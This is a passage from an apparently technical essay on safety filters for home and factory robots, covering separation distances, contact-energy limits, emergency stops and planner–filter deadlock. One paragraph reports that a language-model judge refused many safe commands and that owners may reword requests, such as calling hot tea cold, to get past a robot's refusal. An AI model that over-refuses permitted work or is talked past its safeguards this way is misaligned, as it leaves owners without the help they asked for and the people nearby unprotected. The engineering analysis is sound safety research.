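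*S*_p = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

Suppose a robot is moving towards a worker at 0.5 metres per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake. The terms are:

- *S*_h, the distance the worker could walk before the robot has stopped: 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres
- *S*_r, the distance the robot covers while reacting: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres
- *S*_s, the distance it covers while braking evenly: 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.075 metres
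- *C*, how far a hand or other body part could reach before the sensor detects it: say 0.85 metres
- *Z*_d, the error in the worker's measured position: say 0.10 metres
- *Z*_r, the error in the robot's own position: say 0.02 metres

The total is about 1.74 metres. The largest term, *C*, allows for a worker who leans forward and reaches out, because a laser scanner at shin height detects only legs. This allowance doesn't depend on braking. If cameras reliably tracked the hands, *C* might be close to zero and the distance would fall to about 0.89 metres. The first term, *S*_h, also includes the distance the worker walks while the robot brakes, which was mostly missing from the rule that Huang and colleagues obtained with a language model.

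ISO 13855:2024, a general standard on how far safeguards must be from a hazard, uses a similar formula. Drives and Controls' *safety standard en iso 13855* gives it as *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *DDS* + *Z*, with a minimum of 100 millimetres. *K* is the speed at which the person approaches, *T* is the time until the hazard stops, *DDS* allows for reaching past the sensor and *Z* is an extra allowance. One value for *K* is 2 metres per second, at which the worker in the example could cover 0.80 metres instead of 0.64.

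These figures are for industrial sites, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the companion part of the robot standard, doesn't cover household products. At home, a robot that must stop whenever someone is within 1.74 metres couldn't pass anyone in an ordinary hall or hand a mug to a person in an armchair.

### Limiting the force of contact

The alternative is power and force limiting, which allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays below the level that causes pain or injury.

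The limit depends heavily on whether the person can move away. If the arm bumps a hand in open space, it pushes the hand aside, but a hand pressed against a table has to absorb the blow. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which safe contact forces were up to 20 times higher when the person was free to move. One version of their paper allows a blunt part of the robot to hit a free hand with 0.49 joules of energy and a trapped hand with 0.12. The limit is 0.0275 joules for a trapped head and 0.02 for a sharp edge against a trapped hand.

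An energy limit can be converted into a speed limit using *E* = ½*mv*². In the position Thumm and colleagues used for their collision tests, the arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms. At that mass, 0.49 joules corresponds to 0.48 metres per second and 0.12 joules to 0.24. A late draft of the industrial standard treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, but at that speed this arm would carry about 0.13 joules, slightly above the limit for a trapped hand and nearly five times the limit for a trapped head. The researchers also object that the draft's speed limit lets heavy robots exceed the force limits and does not account for sharp parts.

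Stopping after a collision doesn't solve the problem either. Some robots detect contact from a change in motor current, but by then the first spike of force has already occurred. Stopping at that point helps mainly with the squeeze that follows if the person is trapped.

A gentle knock could still tip the tea robot's mug. The energy limits cover bruises and cuts but not burns, so a bump well within them could scald someone.

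### What SARA shield proves and what its tests measured

*Human-Robot Gym* (2023) presents a set of simulated tasks in which robots work with people. It describes an earlier version of SARA shield that either stopped the arm before contact or slowed it to 5 millimetres per second, almost a hundred times slower than the free-hand limit calculated above. The newer version lets the arm move faster by working out which kind of contact is possible.

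When the reachable sets of the arm and a body part overlap, the software tests whether the arm could trap that part against a fixed surface or between two of its own segments. It rules out trapping if the arm is moving away from the surface, or if the gap is wider than the body part could be. It treats two body parts that might be caught together, such as both hands, as one thicker part. Then it compares the arm's energy with the limit for that body part and that kind of contact. If the energy is too high, the robot follows the last verified slowing movement.

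The filter runs once every 6 milliseconds. In performance tests, the arm covered 93.7% of the path it covered without the filter, compared with 55.9% for a version that stopped the arm before any contact. The newer filter therefore slows the arm less, but Thumm and colleagues did not measure how often the robot completed its task.

To check the energy limits, the researchers had the arm hit a pendulum and calculated the energy it received from how high it swung. They tested five limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules and pendulum masses from about 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms, with five collisions for nearly every combination and 145 collisions in all. The pendulum never received more energy than the limit allowed. At higher speeds it received much less, possibly because the calculation did not account for energy lost in the collisions. The pendulum could swing freely, so the test did not cover trapped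 hands.

The researchers describe SARA shield as "provably safe", meaning that if a moving arm touches someone, the energy of the initial impact stays below the chosen limit. The proof depends on several assumptions. The system must measure the person's position with a known maximum error and delay, for which the researchers used motion-tracking equipment that few homes have. The arm must follow its commands with a known maximum error. The software must have a map of every surface the arm could trap someone against, and somebody must tell it if an unusually large person is nearby. The proof doesn't cover the squeeze after the first half-second, which needs a separate reaction.

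The injury limits come from experiments rather than from the proof. Some limits for sharp parts assume that human skin is similar to an animal's dewclaw, and results vary widely between studies. Engineers would need separate evidence before applying the limits to a toddler. The proof covers only robot arms on a fixed base, and the researchers leave arms on wheels and humanoids to future work.

### Filtering a learned policy without confusing it

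A filter that keeps people safe may still make the robot fail at its task, especially if a neural network controls the robot. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, using diffusion policies. These networks learn from demonstrations in which a human operator guides the robot, and they generate each short batch of movements by gradually refining random noise. If a filter pushes the arm aside, the network receives camera images unlike those it was trained on and may not recover.

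Their filter, PACS, therefore changes the arm's speed but never its path. It fits a smooth trajectory through the batch of movements, then 1,000 times a second uses the same reachability test and reserve braking movement as SARA shield. The researchers also left speed out of the network's inputs so that slowing down wouldn't itself give the network unfamiliar inputs.

They tested it with a Franka FR3 arm on three tasks, running each combination of task and policy 30 times. In the first task, the arm put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones, and it had to stop before any contact. In the second, the arm took a block from a moving hand, with a limit on the impact energy. In the third, it put a fork into a mouth, with the limit set at only 0.001 joules to protect the eyes. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model.

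| Task and policy | Success without PACS | Success with PACS | Time in violation without PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |
| Average | 79% | 80% | 56% |

With 30 runs, each difference in success amounts to a single run, so PACS had no measurable effect on task success. It also reduced the violations to zero. Violations include moments when the arm was moving too fast for the worst thing the person could have done, even if the person didn't do it. The constraints use the same reachable sets as the filter, so the proof predicts zero violations. The result confirms that the software enforced its rule, but it doesn't test the assumptions behind that rule. The feeding figures come from tests on a printed face with a hole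 for the mouth, and the only result the researchers reported with a real person was a demonstration.

On the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 43% of runs with a control barrier filter, compared with 80% with PACS. The barrier filter often pushed the arm off its path into positions from which the policy failed to recover. Römer and colleagues were comparing their own method with just one barrier filter. A planner that can plan from any position would probably cope better with these pushes. Their result is a good reason to judge a filter together with the controller it corrects.

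The simulation results were less favorable to PACS. Over three standard tasks with an object moving across the table, PACS succeeded in 69% or 72% of runs, depending on the rule, and the barrier filter succeeded in 4%. PACS's software succeeded in 70% with the safety interventions switched off, so the interventions had almost no effect on the success rate. But an ordinary controller with no filter succeeded in 91%. The researchers attribute most of that gap to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles, but an owner who installed the whole package would still see the lower success rate.

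### Where the child could be a second from now

Every filter needs a model of how people move. The most cautious model assumes that a person could make any physically possible movement. If the child can move at up to 1.6 metres per second, she could be anywhere in a circle of about 1.3 square metres after 0.4 seconds, 8 square metres after one second and 32 after two, which is larger than many living rooms. A filter that looks ahead only until the robot has stopped can use this model, but one that plans several seconds ahead often can't.

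The limit on how fast a person can move is still an assumption. A hand moving at 2 metres per second would travel 16 centimetres beyond the predicted region in 0.4 seconds. A higher limit makes the guarantee stronger but slows the robot, until at some point it hardly moves. Hsu and colleagues see such limits as part of the operating domain, the conditions in which the safety claim is meant to hold. On this view, the guarantee does not cover a child who moves faster than the limit.

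Another option is to count only collisions for which the robot would be at fault. SARA shield does this in part, because it treats a stationary robot as safe even if a person walks into it. It also assumes that people don't move into a harmful contact, so the two never meet faster than the robot is moving. If an arm is moving at 0.2 metres per second and a child runs into it at 2 metres per second, they meet at 2.2 metres per second, 11 times the arm's speed. Because energy depends on the square of speed, the energy could be about 120 times what SARA shield calculated.

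This may be reasonable for a trained worker who knows not to run at a robot. It also lets the robot keep moving when someone is merely nearby. But a toddler doesn't know not to run at it, and finding her at fault for a collision would not make her injury acceptable to her parents.

The third option is to learn from recordings how people usually move. A child walking along the hall towards the kitchen will probably keep going, and a filter that relies on such predictions can leave more of the room open to the robot. However, the predictions will sometimes be wrong, so the filter also needs an estimate of how large the errors are.

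Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to any predictor. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method runs the predictor on a separate set of cases with known outcomes and takes a quantile of the error sizes as the margin for later predictions. Suppose engineers record 99 walks through the home and measure how far each person was from the position predicted one second earlier. For 90% coverage, they take the 90th smallest error. If it is 0.35 metres, the filter draws a circle of that radius around each new prediction, and the person will be inside it at least 90% of the time.

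This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, though the circles are then larger. But it requires that the new case could equally well have been any of the calibration cases. Walks recorded from adults in the daytime give no guarantee for a child at bedtime. The robot's own behaviour can also break this assumption. If people gave it plenty of room during calibration because it was unfamiliar, they may give it less a month later.

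The 90% is also an average over all cases. If a tenth of the walks belong to the child, the circle could contain adults 95% of the time and her only 45% of the time, and the average would still be 90%. The 90% also applies to only one prediction at a time. If a journey needs ten predictions and their errors are independent, all ten will be correct only about 35% of the time. Engineers can demand more coverage, but with 99 recordings, the margin for 99% coverage is already the largest error they recorded. For 99.9%, they would need at least 999 recordings.

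The same technique also applies to the earlier temporal-logic rules. Wan and colleagues describe systems that calibrate the margin by which a predicted movement satisfies such a rule. If the robot is predicted to stay 0.2 metres beyond the required distance from the child, but the calibrated error is 0.35 metres, the filter can't count the rule as satisfied.

Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable where the stakes are limited, such as for a robot vacuum cleaner that may occasionally bump into something. They are warier of them for cars, because the average can look acceptable even when it includes a rare but catastrophic kind of failure. A robot carrying boiling water around a toddler is probably more like the car. One reasonable compromise is to use learned predictions to choose a route that seldom requires braking, and to keep the worst-case test for the stop itself.

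### Learned filters for spills and toppling

Distances and speeds don't describe every physical accident. Engineers can still write an equation for a simple spill. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the surface of the tea tilts by about 11.5 degrees relative to the mug. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the tea rises by about 8 millimetres at the front edge, and more if it sloshes. A filter could limit braking to prevent a spill, but it would then have to keep the robot farther from the child. But nobody has a good equation for what happens when a robot pulls a half-open bag of rice out from under a pile of dishes.

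Latent safety filters try to learn such hazards from data. A neural network first compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state *z*. A second network, the world model *f*, learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action *a*. Another learned function, ℓ(*z*), is positive if nothing has gone wrong in a state and negative if, say, rice has spilled. The software then learns a value that satisfies

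*V*(*z*) = min(ℓ(*z*), max_a *V*(*f*(*z*, *a*)))

*V* is the worst score the robot would encounter from that state on if it always took the safest action. A positive value means the robot can still avoid a spill, even if the bag has already begun to tip. When the controller proposes an action that would make the value negative, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

If all of these functions were exact, the states with a positive value would form the largest safe set, and the filter would be "perfect" as Hsu and colleagues define the term. In practice, each function is a neural network fitted to a limited number of examples. The network for *V* may be right about 99.9% of the states in a test and wrong about a few near the boundary, where accuracy matters most. The filter also chooses the action with the highest value, so it tends to favour actions whose safety the network overestimates.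 The proof requires the equation to hold in every state the robot might reach, and a low average error doesn't establish that.

Verifying the finished network separately could restore part of the proof. This would require showing that, from every state the network classifies as safe, at least one available action leads to another such state, and that none of these states is a failure. This is sometimes possible for a small network and a simple robot. But even a successful proof would cover only the learned world model, and there is no independent equation for the rice to check that model against. Wan and colleagues place latent safety filters among the methods whose signals come from the model itself, and warn that such signals are only an indirect measure of how well the robot is doing.

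A learned filter may still prevent many more spills than no filter. Engineers can also pass the action it proposes through a simpler, verified filter for distance and speed. The second filter's guarantee still holds, but it covers only collisions, so evidence about spills has to come from testing.

### Late detection, slippery floors and jerky stops

A verified filter usually fails because one of its assumptions is false, such as how quickly it will detect a person. If a robot and a person are approaching each other at a combined 2.1 metres per second, an unexpected delay of 150 milliseconds, as in Negri's warehouse analysis, uses up about 32 centimetres of the protective distance. Engineers can allow for people the sensors can't see by having the filter assume that someone might be standing just behind every sofa and door, but then the robot has to slow down at each of them.

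An error in the robot's own model can be harder to notice, because the filter may work normally for months before conditions change. Suppose the filter's calculations use a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared for the base. The wheels can brake that hard only if the coefficient of friction with the floor is above about 0.2. On tiles wet with spilled tea it might be 0.1, and the stopping distance from 1 metre per second would double from 25 to 51 centimetres. Similarly, if the arm in the earlier example picks up a 2-kilogram pan that the software treats as empty and almost weightless, a movement calculated to carry 0.49 joules would carry about 0.72.

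Software can monitor for signs of both errors. If the base slows less than expected after a command, or the motors need more torque than expected to hold the arm still, the robot's true behaviour may be outside the range assumed in the proof. The robot should then switch to a lower speed and a larger distance. This helps only if the robot detects the problem before it needs the brakes, so a short brake test at the start of each journey could be worthwhile.

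A robot can move jerkily even when every assumption holds. If a filter allows full speed on one side of a boundary and brakes fully on the other, the robot can lurch when someone stands near it. The robot brakes, starts again when the person shifts back a few centimetres, then brakes once more. Hobbs and colleagues credit barrier functions with smoother corrections, since their limits tighten gradually. PACS also smooths the movement by limiting how abruptly each joint may accelerate. Engineers can reduce the lurching further by making the distance required for restarting larger than the distance that triggers a stop.

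A person in an armchair can't tell whether a robot's lurch is a fault or a successful safety intervention. If the robot stops and starts half a metre away with a full mug, the person may well reach out to take it and put their hand in the space the safety filter was meant to keep clear.

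## What the robot does when a check refuses

Blocking an action does not by itself make anyone safe, because the robot may still be rolling or holding a mug of hot tea over somebody's lap. The fallback has to deal with these hazards. A plan check usually rejects a plan while the robot is standing still, so there is time to look for another, but a motion filter blocks a motion already under way, when a wrong response can hurt someone within a second.

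### Six responses, from milliseconds to minutes

The times below are rough guesses for the tea robot.

| Response | Time | Right when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the motion | milliseconds | a small change in speed or direction satisfies every rule | the change pushes the arm into a pose the controller can't handle |
| Brake | tenths of a second | the robot is stable at rest and its load can take the deceleration | it is balancing, carrying liquid or pressing on someone |
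| Retreat | about a second | someone is still approaching and the sensors show clear space behind | the dog is asleep behind the wheels |
| Stabilise or set down the load | several seconds | the robot has stopped but can't safely go on holding the load | the only free surface is within the child's reach |
| Replan | seconds to a minute | the robot can wait safely and another route or order of steps may exist | the room changes faster than the planner works |
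| Ask a person | seconds to many minutes | nothing is urgent and somebody has the missing fact or permission | nobody answers |

A robot often uses several of these in turn. If the child runs into the hall, the filter slows the wheels and then stops them, the planner looks for another route, and if there isn't one, the robot asks the person in the armchair what to do. Tsai and colleagues point out that cancelling a task leaves the load in the gripper. If a new request arrives while the robot is holding the tea, it should put the tea somewhere safe first. They call an unfinished task that ends without harm "safe non-completion", and want tests to count it separately from accidents and needless refusals.

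It helps to prepare the fallback before anything goes wrong, as SARA shield does with its reserve braking movement. Liu and Althoff's method also checks in advance what forces the fail-safe manoeuvres could exert on a person. But a fallback that satisfies one rule can break another. If the robot is moving the desk lamp whose cord is caught on a glass pitcher, an abrupt stop may protect the arm but leave the cord pulling on the pitcher.

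### Stopping with a full mug

Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment with water to show that hard braking can be dangerous. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) had a Franka arm carry an open cylinder of water 80 millimetres wide and triggered an emergency stop when the arm was moving at about half a metre per second.

The first controller was designed to stop the arm quickly. It penalised abrupt changes in acceleration but did not model the water. The arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by up to 22.3 degrees. The second controller modelled the water and was designed to keep the tilt below 5 degrees. The arm took 0.87 seconds to stop, and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The water rises up the wall by the cylinder's radius times the tangent of the tilt, which is 16.4 millimetres for the first stop and 3.7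 millimetres for the second. With a centimetre of free space below the rim, only the first stop would have caused a spill.

The second controller treats the water as a small pendulum hanging in the container, with the water's surface always at right angles to the pendulum's rod. It repeatedly plans accelerations that slow the arm as fast as possible while keeping the rod nearly in line with the container. It can also tilt the container, much as a waiter tips a tray when he has to stop suddenly.

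The gentler stop takes 0.14 seconds longer, and in that time a child moving at 1.6 metres per second covers another 22 centimetres. A filter that uses the same braking distance for a full mug and an empty one will therefore either slow the robot needlessly when the mug is empty or spill the tea when it is full.

The result depends on a good model of the liquid. When Hynninen and Kyrki gave the controller a pendulum length that was 50% too long, the tilt reached 8.1 degrees. The right length depends on the container's shape and how full it is, and they note that coffee mugs are harder to model than cylinders. Their method also assumes that the water is level with the container when the stop begins, and that the arm may move in any direction as it slows, which it can't do with a child on one side. These figures come from one movement of a fixed arm. A base on wheels has fewer ways to compensate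 and would probably need longer to stop.

Sometimes every way of stopping causes a collision or a spill. Tsai and colleagues would have the robot avoid the person first and then limit the spill. If the robot is carrying boiling tea and its base moves slowly, limiting the spill first might do less harm.

### Stopping on two legs

A two-legged robot, unlike a wheeled base, falls over when its power fails, so its emergency stop has to be a controlled movement into a stable stance. That movement doesn't succeed from every position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict when it will succeed. They recorded the states of a Unitree G1 humanoid as it picked an object from a conveyor cart, carried it elsewhere and released it. They then started the stopping movement from those states in a simulator and noted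 whether the simulated robot fell or hit something.

Most failures in the simulated tests were collisions rather than falls. The arms hit something on their way to the resting pose after the legs had stopped. On five new runs by the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but wrongly flagged 30.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, extra grip on the floor cut the share of unsafe states it recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%. The researchers attribute this to the feet sticking, so that the robot's momentum tips it over them. On a wheeled base, more grip would make stopping easier.

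Sun and colleagues say their monitor can satisfy SIL 2, the second of four reliability levels in industrial standards for safety functions, because it recognised more than 99% of unsafe states at one setting. It did so only in simulation, where it also misjudged 38% of safe states. SIL 2 also has requirements for hardware and the development process, which a network's accuracy doesn't measure.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026), when the stop command arrives, the robot decides whether to try to stay upright. One network, trained on the outcomes of earlier simulated stops, estimates the chance of a successful stop, and another uses the robot's height, tilt and speed to estimate the danger. If the estimated chance was too low or the estimated danger too high in any of the last few readings, the joints switch to damping, which resists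 movement but doesn't hold the robot up, so it falls.

Long and colleagues simulated 179,650 stops, starting from poses and speeds in recordings of human movement, and the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4%. The two networks together approved only 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. If these figures all describe the same set of stops, the networks approved roughly 113,000, about 250 of them wrongly. About 173,000 stops would have succeeded, so the robot would have dropped to the floor in about a third of the cases where it could have stayed standing. That might be acceptable in an empty test area, but not beside a toddler. Long and colleagues describe the damped fall as a basic fallback that others can replace with a better one.

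The danger estimate may be more useful earlier, when a planner could use it to avoid movements that the robot can't safely interrupt. In another test, Long and colleagues triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of each of 59 simulated movements, including dancing and running. The stop failed in 45 of 50 trials on the movements with the highest estimated danger and in 9 of 510 on those with the lowest.

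### Acting before the last safe option is gone

Fraichard and Asama introduced the term "inevitable collision state" in 2003 for a state from which a robot will hit something whatever it does next. Suppose the tea robot is driving down a narrow hall at 0.5 metres per second and the child sits down in front of it, leaving no room to steer around her. The robot needs about 6 centimetres to stop if it brakes hard, at 2 metres per second squared, and 25 centimetres if it brakes gently enough to keep the tea in the mug, at 0.5 metres per second squared.

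| Distance to the child | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| more than 25 cm | no collision, no spill | no collision, possible spill |
| 6 to 25 cm | collision | no collision, possible spill |
| less than 6 cm | collision | collision |

Only the last row describes an inevitable collision state, but the robot already has no harmless option in the middle row. A filter that tests only for collisions would let the robot keep driving through all the distances in the middle row. To protect the child from the tea as well, the filter has to act while she is still more than 25 centimetres away, and a reaction time of 0.15 seconds adds 7.5 centimetres to that distance.

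Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested a safety check that predicts only one step ahead. They had language models steer a simulated car past obstacles. If a monitor predicted that the next action would cause a crash, a separate recovery policy took over the steering. When the recovery policy steered the whole way, the car reached its goal in 81.9% of runs. When it took over only after the monitor raised an alarm, it hardly improved the language models' success rate, because the alarm often came too late for the car to turn.

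### The freezing robot

A filter that acts early enough to prevent every possible collision may leave the robot with no permitted move. The further ahead in time the filter looks, the larger the area each person could reach, and with several people in a room these areas soon cover the floor. The robot then stands still, although a person could easily walk through the room. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

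They argued that predicting each person's path more accurately would not solve it. People in a crowd make room for one another as they walk, so software that predicts each path as though the robot weren't there may find no gap. Their own planner predicted the movements of the people and the robot together, so it could allow for people stepping aside. Trautman and colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs through dense crowds. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best version.

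A toddler may walk straight at the robot instead of stepping aside, so the tea robot's motion filter shouldn't depend on her cooperation. The planner can still use a model of cooperation to choose a good moment to leave the kitchen. It should also consider where the robot might freeze, because waiting in the kitchen is harmless but freezing in a doorway may block the only way out. The robot should therefore enter a doorway only when it is likely to get through.

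### Vetoes, deadlock and oscillation

A robot can also get stuck when its planner and filter both work as designed. Suppose the planner chooses a path that passes 60 centimetres from an armchair, but the filter requires 74 centimetres when someone is sitting in it. The filter stops the wheels. The planner has no record of the 74-centimetre rule, so it plans again from where the robot stands and returns the same path, which the filter can keep rejecting indefinitely.

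Deadlock can occur even without replanning. Suppose the side table is directly behind a person who is standing still. The controller commands the wheels straight ahead, and the filter selects the closest permitted command. At the edge of the permitted area, that command is a speed of zero, because any sideways movement would differ even more from the original command. The robot then stays there until the person moves, even if there is room to go around them.

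A tea robot can oscillate between two routes if a child keeps going in and out of the hall. From the kitchen, the hall route costs 7, or 13 with the penalty for passing the child, and the dining-room route costs 10. When she enters the hall, the robot sets off through the dining room. After it has gone a metre, she leaves. Going back and taking the hall now costs 8, while carrying on costs 9, so the robot turns round. By the time it reaches the kitchen, she is in the hall again. Adding a cost of 2 for any change of route would have kept the robot going through the dining room.

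### Making the planner allow for the filter

The easiest remedy is to send the planner the reason for the filter's refusal. Experiments with SafeInferCom showed that such feedback improves repairs after a plan check. A motion filter could similarly report the rule, the person or object involved and the distance required. Given a message such as "keep 74 centimetres from the armchair" instead of just "blocked", the planner can find a wider path. This leaves the filter's proof unchanged, but the planner gets the information only after the robot has had to stop.

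SHARP, which Hu, Nakamura and Fisac introduced in 2022, plans for interventions in advance. Its name stands for "shielding-aware robust planning", and a shield here is a filter that overrides the planner. The planner estimates how likely people are to behave in different ways, works out when the filter would step in, and includes the cost of those interventions when comparing plans. Suppose an emergency stop costs the tea robot 20, in delay and spilled tea. If the chance of one is 30% in the hall and 5% in the dining room, the expected costs are

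hall: 7 + 0.30 × 20 = 13

dining room: 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 11

so the robot takes the longer route. In simulated driving, with human trajectories from recordings of real traffic, SHARP performed better than a planner that ignored the same filter, and was equally safe. If its probabilities are wrong, the robot will stop more often than it needs to, but the filter still applies the same test.

Engineers on UnCoVerCPS, a European research project, ran into a related problem on a real machine. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the project wanted to verify each action of a system, such as a lane change by an automated car, before the system carried it out. Althoff and Pegman (2018), in *Human Robot Interaction*, describe how they applied this to GRAIL, a robot that assembles food products next to human workers at up to 60 picks a minute. In the first version, the control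 system proposed many short plans and the verifier chose the safest. Short plans let the robot react quickly, but nearly all were alike, so the verifier had no real alternatives to choose from.

The team then added a "plan chooser" above the verifier. It compared longer plans by how long they took, how much food might be wasted at the end of a conveyor, and how far they kept the robot from the worker's predicted position. Distance from the worker counted only when the worker's area overlapped the robot's, and then it had the largest weight. A plan with more clearance is less likely to be interrupted, so the plan chooser resembles SHARP with simpler arithmetic. Althoff and Pegman say predicting movement greatly improved the system's flexibility, but they had not yet compared the plan chooser with the verifier alone.

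They conclude that the method cannot be applied as a simple "end filter" or "wrapper". Parts of the robot's own code had to meet at least SIL 2, and that code could not share computing resources with less rigorously developed software. This qualifies the claim that engineers can put one filter under any controller. The proof may still hold if the controller changes, but the robot also needs a planner that gives the filter useful alternatives and hardware that separates the planner from the filter.

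Pandya and colleagues replace refusal with a learned recovery. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model trained on the eventual outcomes of actions in a simulator. It learns both to predict a later failure and to choose the action most likely to prevent it. When it expects the main model's action to end in failure, it substitutes its own. They first let each candidate steer the simulated car by itself:

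| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A policy with direct access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard also had the highest success rate as a guardrail for three other models. A guardrail that could only refuse had the lowest failure rate, but this was because the simulation ended as soon as it refused, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

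ReGuard's main weakness is that it overestimates its ability to recover. It had classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its recovery failed. Around people this is the worse kind of mistake, because the guardrail lets the robot continue into a situation it can't get out of. The researchers tested ReGuard only in simulated driving and online shopping, and training it requires a simulator that reliably detects harm, which doesn't exist for most of what happens in a home. I would be cautious about using it in place of a verified stop, though it could generate a recovery for a simpler filter to check.

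### How people respond to stops and refusals

Most of the evidence about people comes from factories and laboratories. Lasota and Shah (2015) had 20 people place screws while a robot arm worked beside them. When the arm's planner avoided places the person was about to reach, people finished 5.6% faster and stayed 15% farther from the arm than with an ordinary planner. They also felt safer and were more satisfied with the robot. Planning that reduces the need for stops therefore seems to improve more than the robot's speed. However, the arm also took different paths, so the study can't show how much of the difference was due to stopping.

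People learn to ignore alarms that are often false. In laboratory tests by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants' response rates were about the same as the share of alarms that had proved genuine. If nine out of ten of the tea robot's stops are needless, its owner may start reaching past it for the mug every time it stops, even when the stop is necessary.

People also disable safeguards that get in their way. A 2006 survey by German accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, temporarily or permanently. A home robot's check could be easier to bypass, because the owner can reword the request. If the robot won't carry hot tea past the child, the owner may tell it that the tea is cold. When Obi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge commands, it failed to authorise 40 of 83 safe ones. At that rate, an owner would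 often have a reason to try rewording.

A refusal can also change someone's mind. Briggs and Scheutz (2014) had a robot protest when people told it to knock down a tower it had built, and some of them stopped insisting. The study used one short session with an unfamiliar robot, and the effect may wear off after many refusals. Giving the reason and a choice would probably help, such as "The child is in the hall. I can wait until she has gone, or leave the tea on the counter." The owner could then call the child out of the hall, which is easier than tricking the robot and makes the errand safer.

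## Why no check can show that every action is acceptable or best

The owner usually notices when a check refuses an action and may ask why, but nobody notices when it passes one, and people can easily assume that the check has established more than it has. Several arguments from engineering, mathematics and ethics point to limits on what any check can establish. They vary a lot in strength, and engineers have good answers to some of them.

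### A pass depends on a rule, a model and an estimate

Tsai and colleagues list six things that have to stay connected when a robot delivers a hot drink: the task, the safety requirement people intend, the software's version of that requirement, the evidence the software uses, the action it permits, and what physically happens. A check compares a proposed action with the software's version of the requirement, using the evidence available at that moment. That version may leave out a dog, the evidence may be ten seconds old, or the wheels may slip.

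Their example of a desk lamp whose cord is caught around a pitcher's handle shows that a movement can pass a safety check and still do harm. If the rule is that the arm must stay at least 10 centimetres from any glass, and the arm never comes within 30, the log shows a margin of 20 centimetres even as the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. A faster check of the same rule, or one with a stronger proof, would also have passed the movement.

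Several faults could have caused this accident. The cameras may have missed that the cord passes through the handle, which is a grounding failure. The robot may have recorded the cord correctly but predicted that the pitcher would not move. Or it may have predicted the fall but had no rule against it, or had a rule and failed to enforce it. Each fault would need a different repair, so engineers need to record what the robot detected and predicted as well as what broke.

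Tsai and colleagues name two things a robot has to maintain throughout a task. Protection validity means that the active constraints express the right requirement for the current situation and its history. Protection viability means that the robot still has a way to satisfy those constraints. A robot that fails to detect the cord lacks validity, even though it could easily have left the lamp alone. If a robot detects the cord only when the pitcher is already tipping, and its only gripper is holding the lamp, it has the right constraint but may have no way to satisfy it.

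Detecting a hazard can also rule out the robot's fallback. Suppose the fallback is to put the lamp down at the far end of the desk. Once the robot detects the cord, it has to rule out that movement too, because the cord would tighten on the way. Interruptions add another difficulty. The robot may notice the cord, postpone the job, carry out another request, and come back an hour later. If it no longer has a record of the cord by then, the check may approve the movement that the robot was right to postpone.

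One good response is to treat anything unresolved as possibly dangerous. If the robot can't see where the cord goes, Tsai and colleagues would have it look from another angle or ask the user. If it still can't tell, it should keep a constraint that is safe in every remaining case, or leave the lamp where it is. This works only for uncertainty that the software can represent. If the software can't represent a cord pulling on something, it won't register any uncertainty to resolve. A second check might look for missing relationships, but it could find only those on its own list. Sometimes the robot also lacks the right sensor. For example, a hot glass can look almost the same as a cold one from every angle.

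*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* calls it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system. But it argues that formal models are still worth building because they require engineers to write down their assumptions about the person, the robot and the surroundings. Engineers can then see when the guarantee no longer applies and design the robot to fail gently in those cases.

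### Why permitted steps don't add up to the best route

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) separate people's needs, which they treat as constraints that must always hold, from people's values, which they treat as an objective for the system to maximise. A motion filter enforces only the constraints and relies on the planner to pursue the objective.

Staying close to the planner's command can be inefficient. Suppose the tea robot works in a larger home, where each metre of driving carries a penalty of 1. The planner chooses the shortest route to the armchair, which goes through the dining room. The child is playing by the dining room's far door, so the filter blocks the robot from going through it with hot tea. The planner has no record of this.

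| Route | Cost | Does the filter allow all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the dining room | 4 + 6 = 10 | no, the last 6 metres pass the child |
| Through the study | 12 | yes |
| Into the dining room, out by its side door and through the sunroom | 4 + 14 = 18 | yes |

The first 4 metres break no rule, so the filter does not change the command. In the middle of the dining room, the planner commands the robot to go straight ahead, but the filter blocks this and selects the nearest permitted movement, towards the side door. The robot then keeps taking the permitted step closest to its planned direction and reaches the armchair at a total cost of 18.

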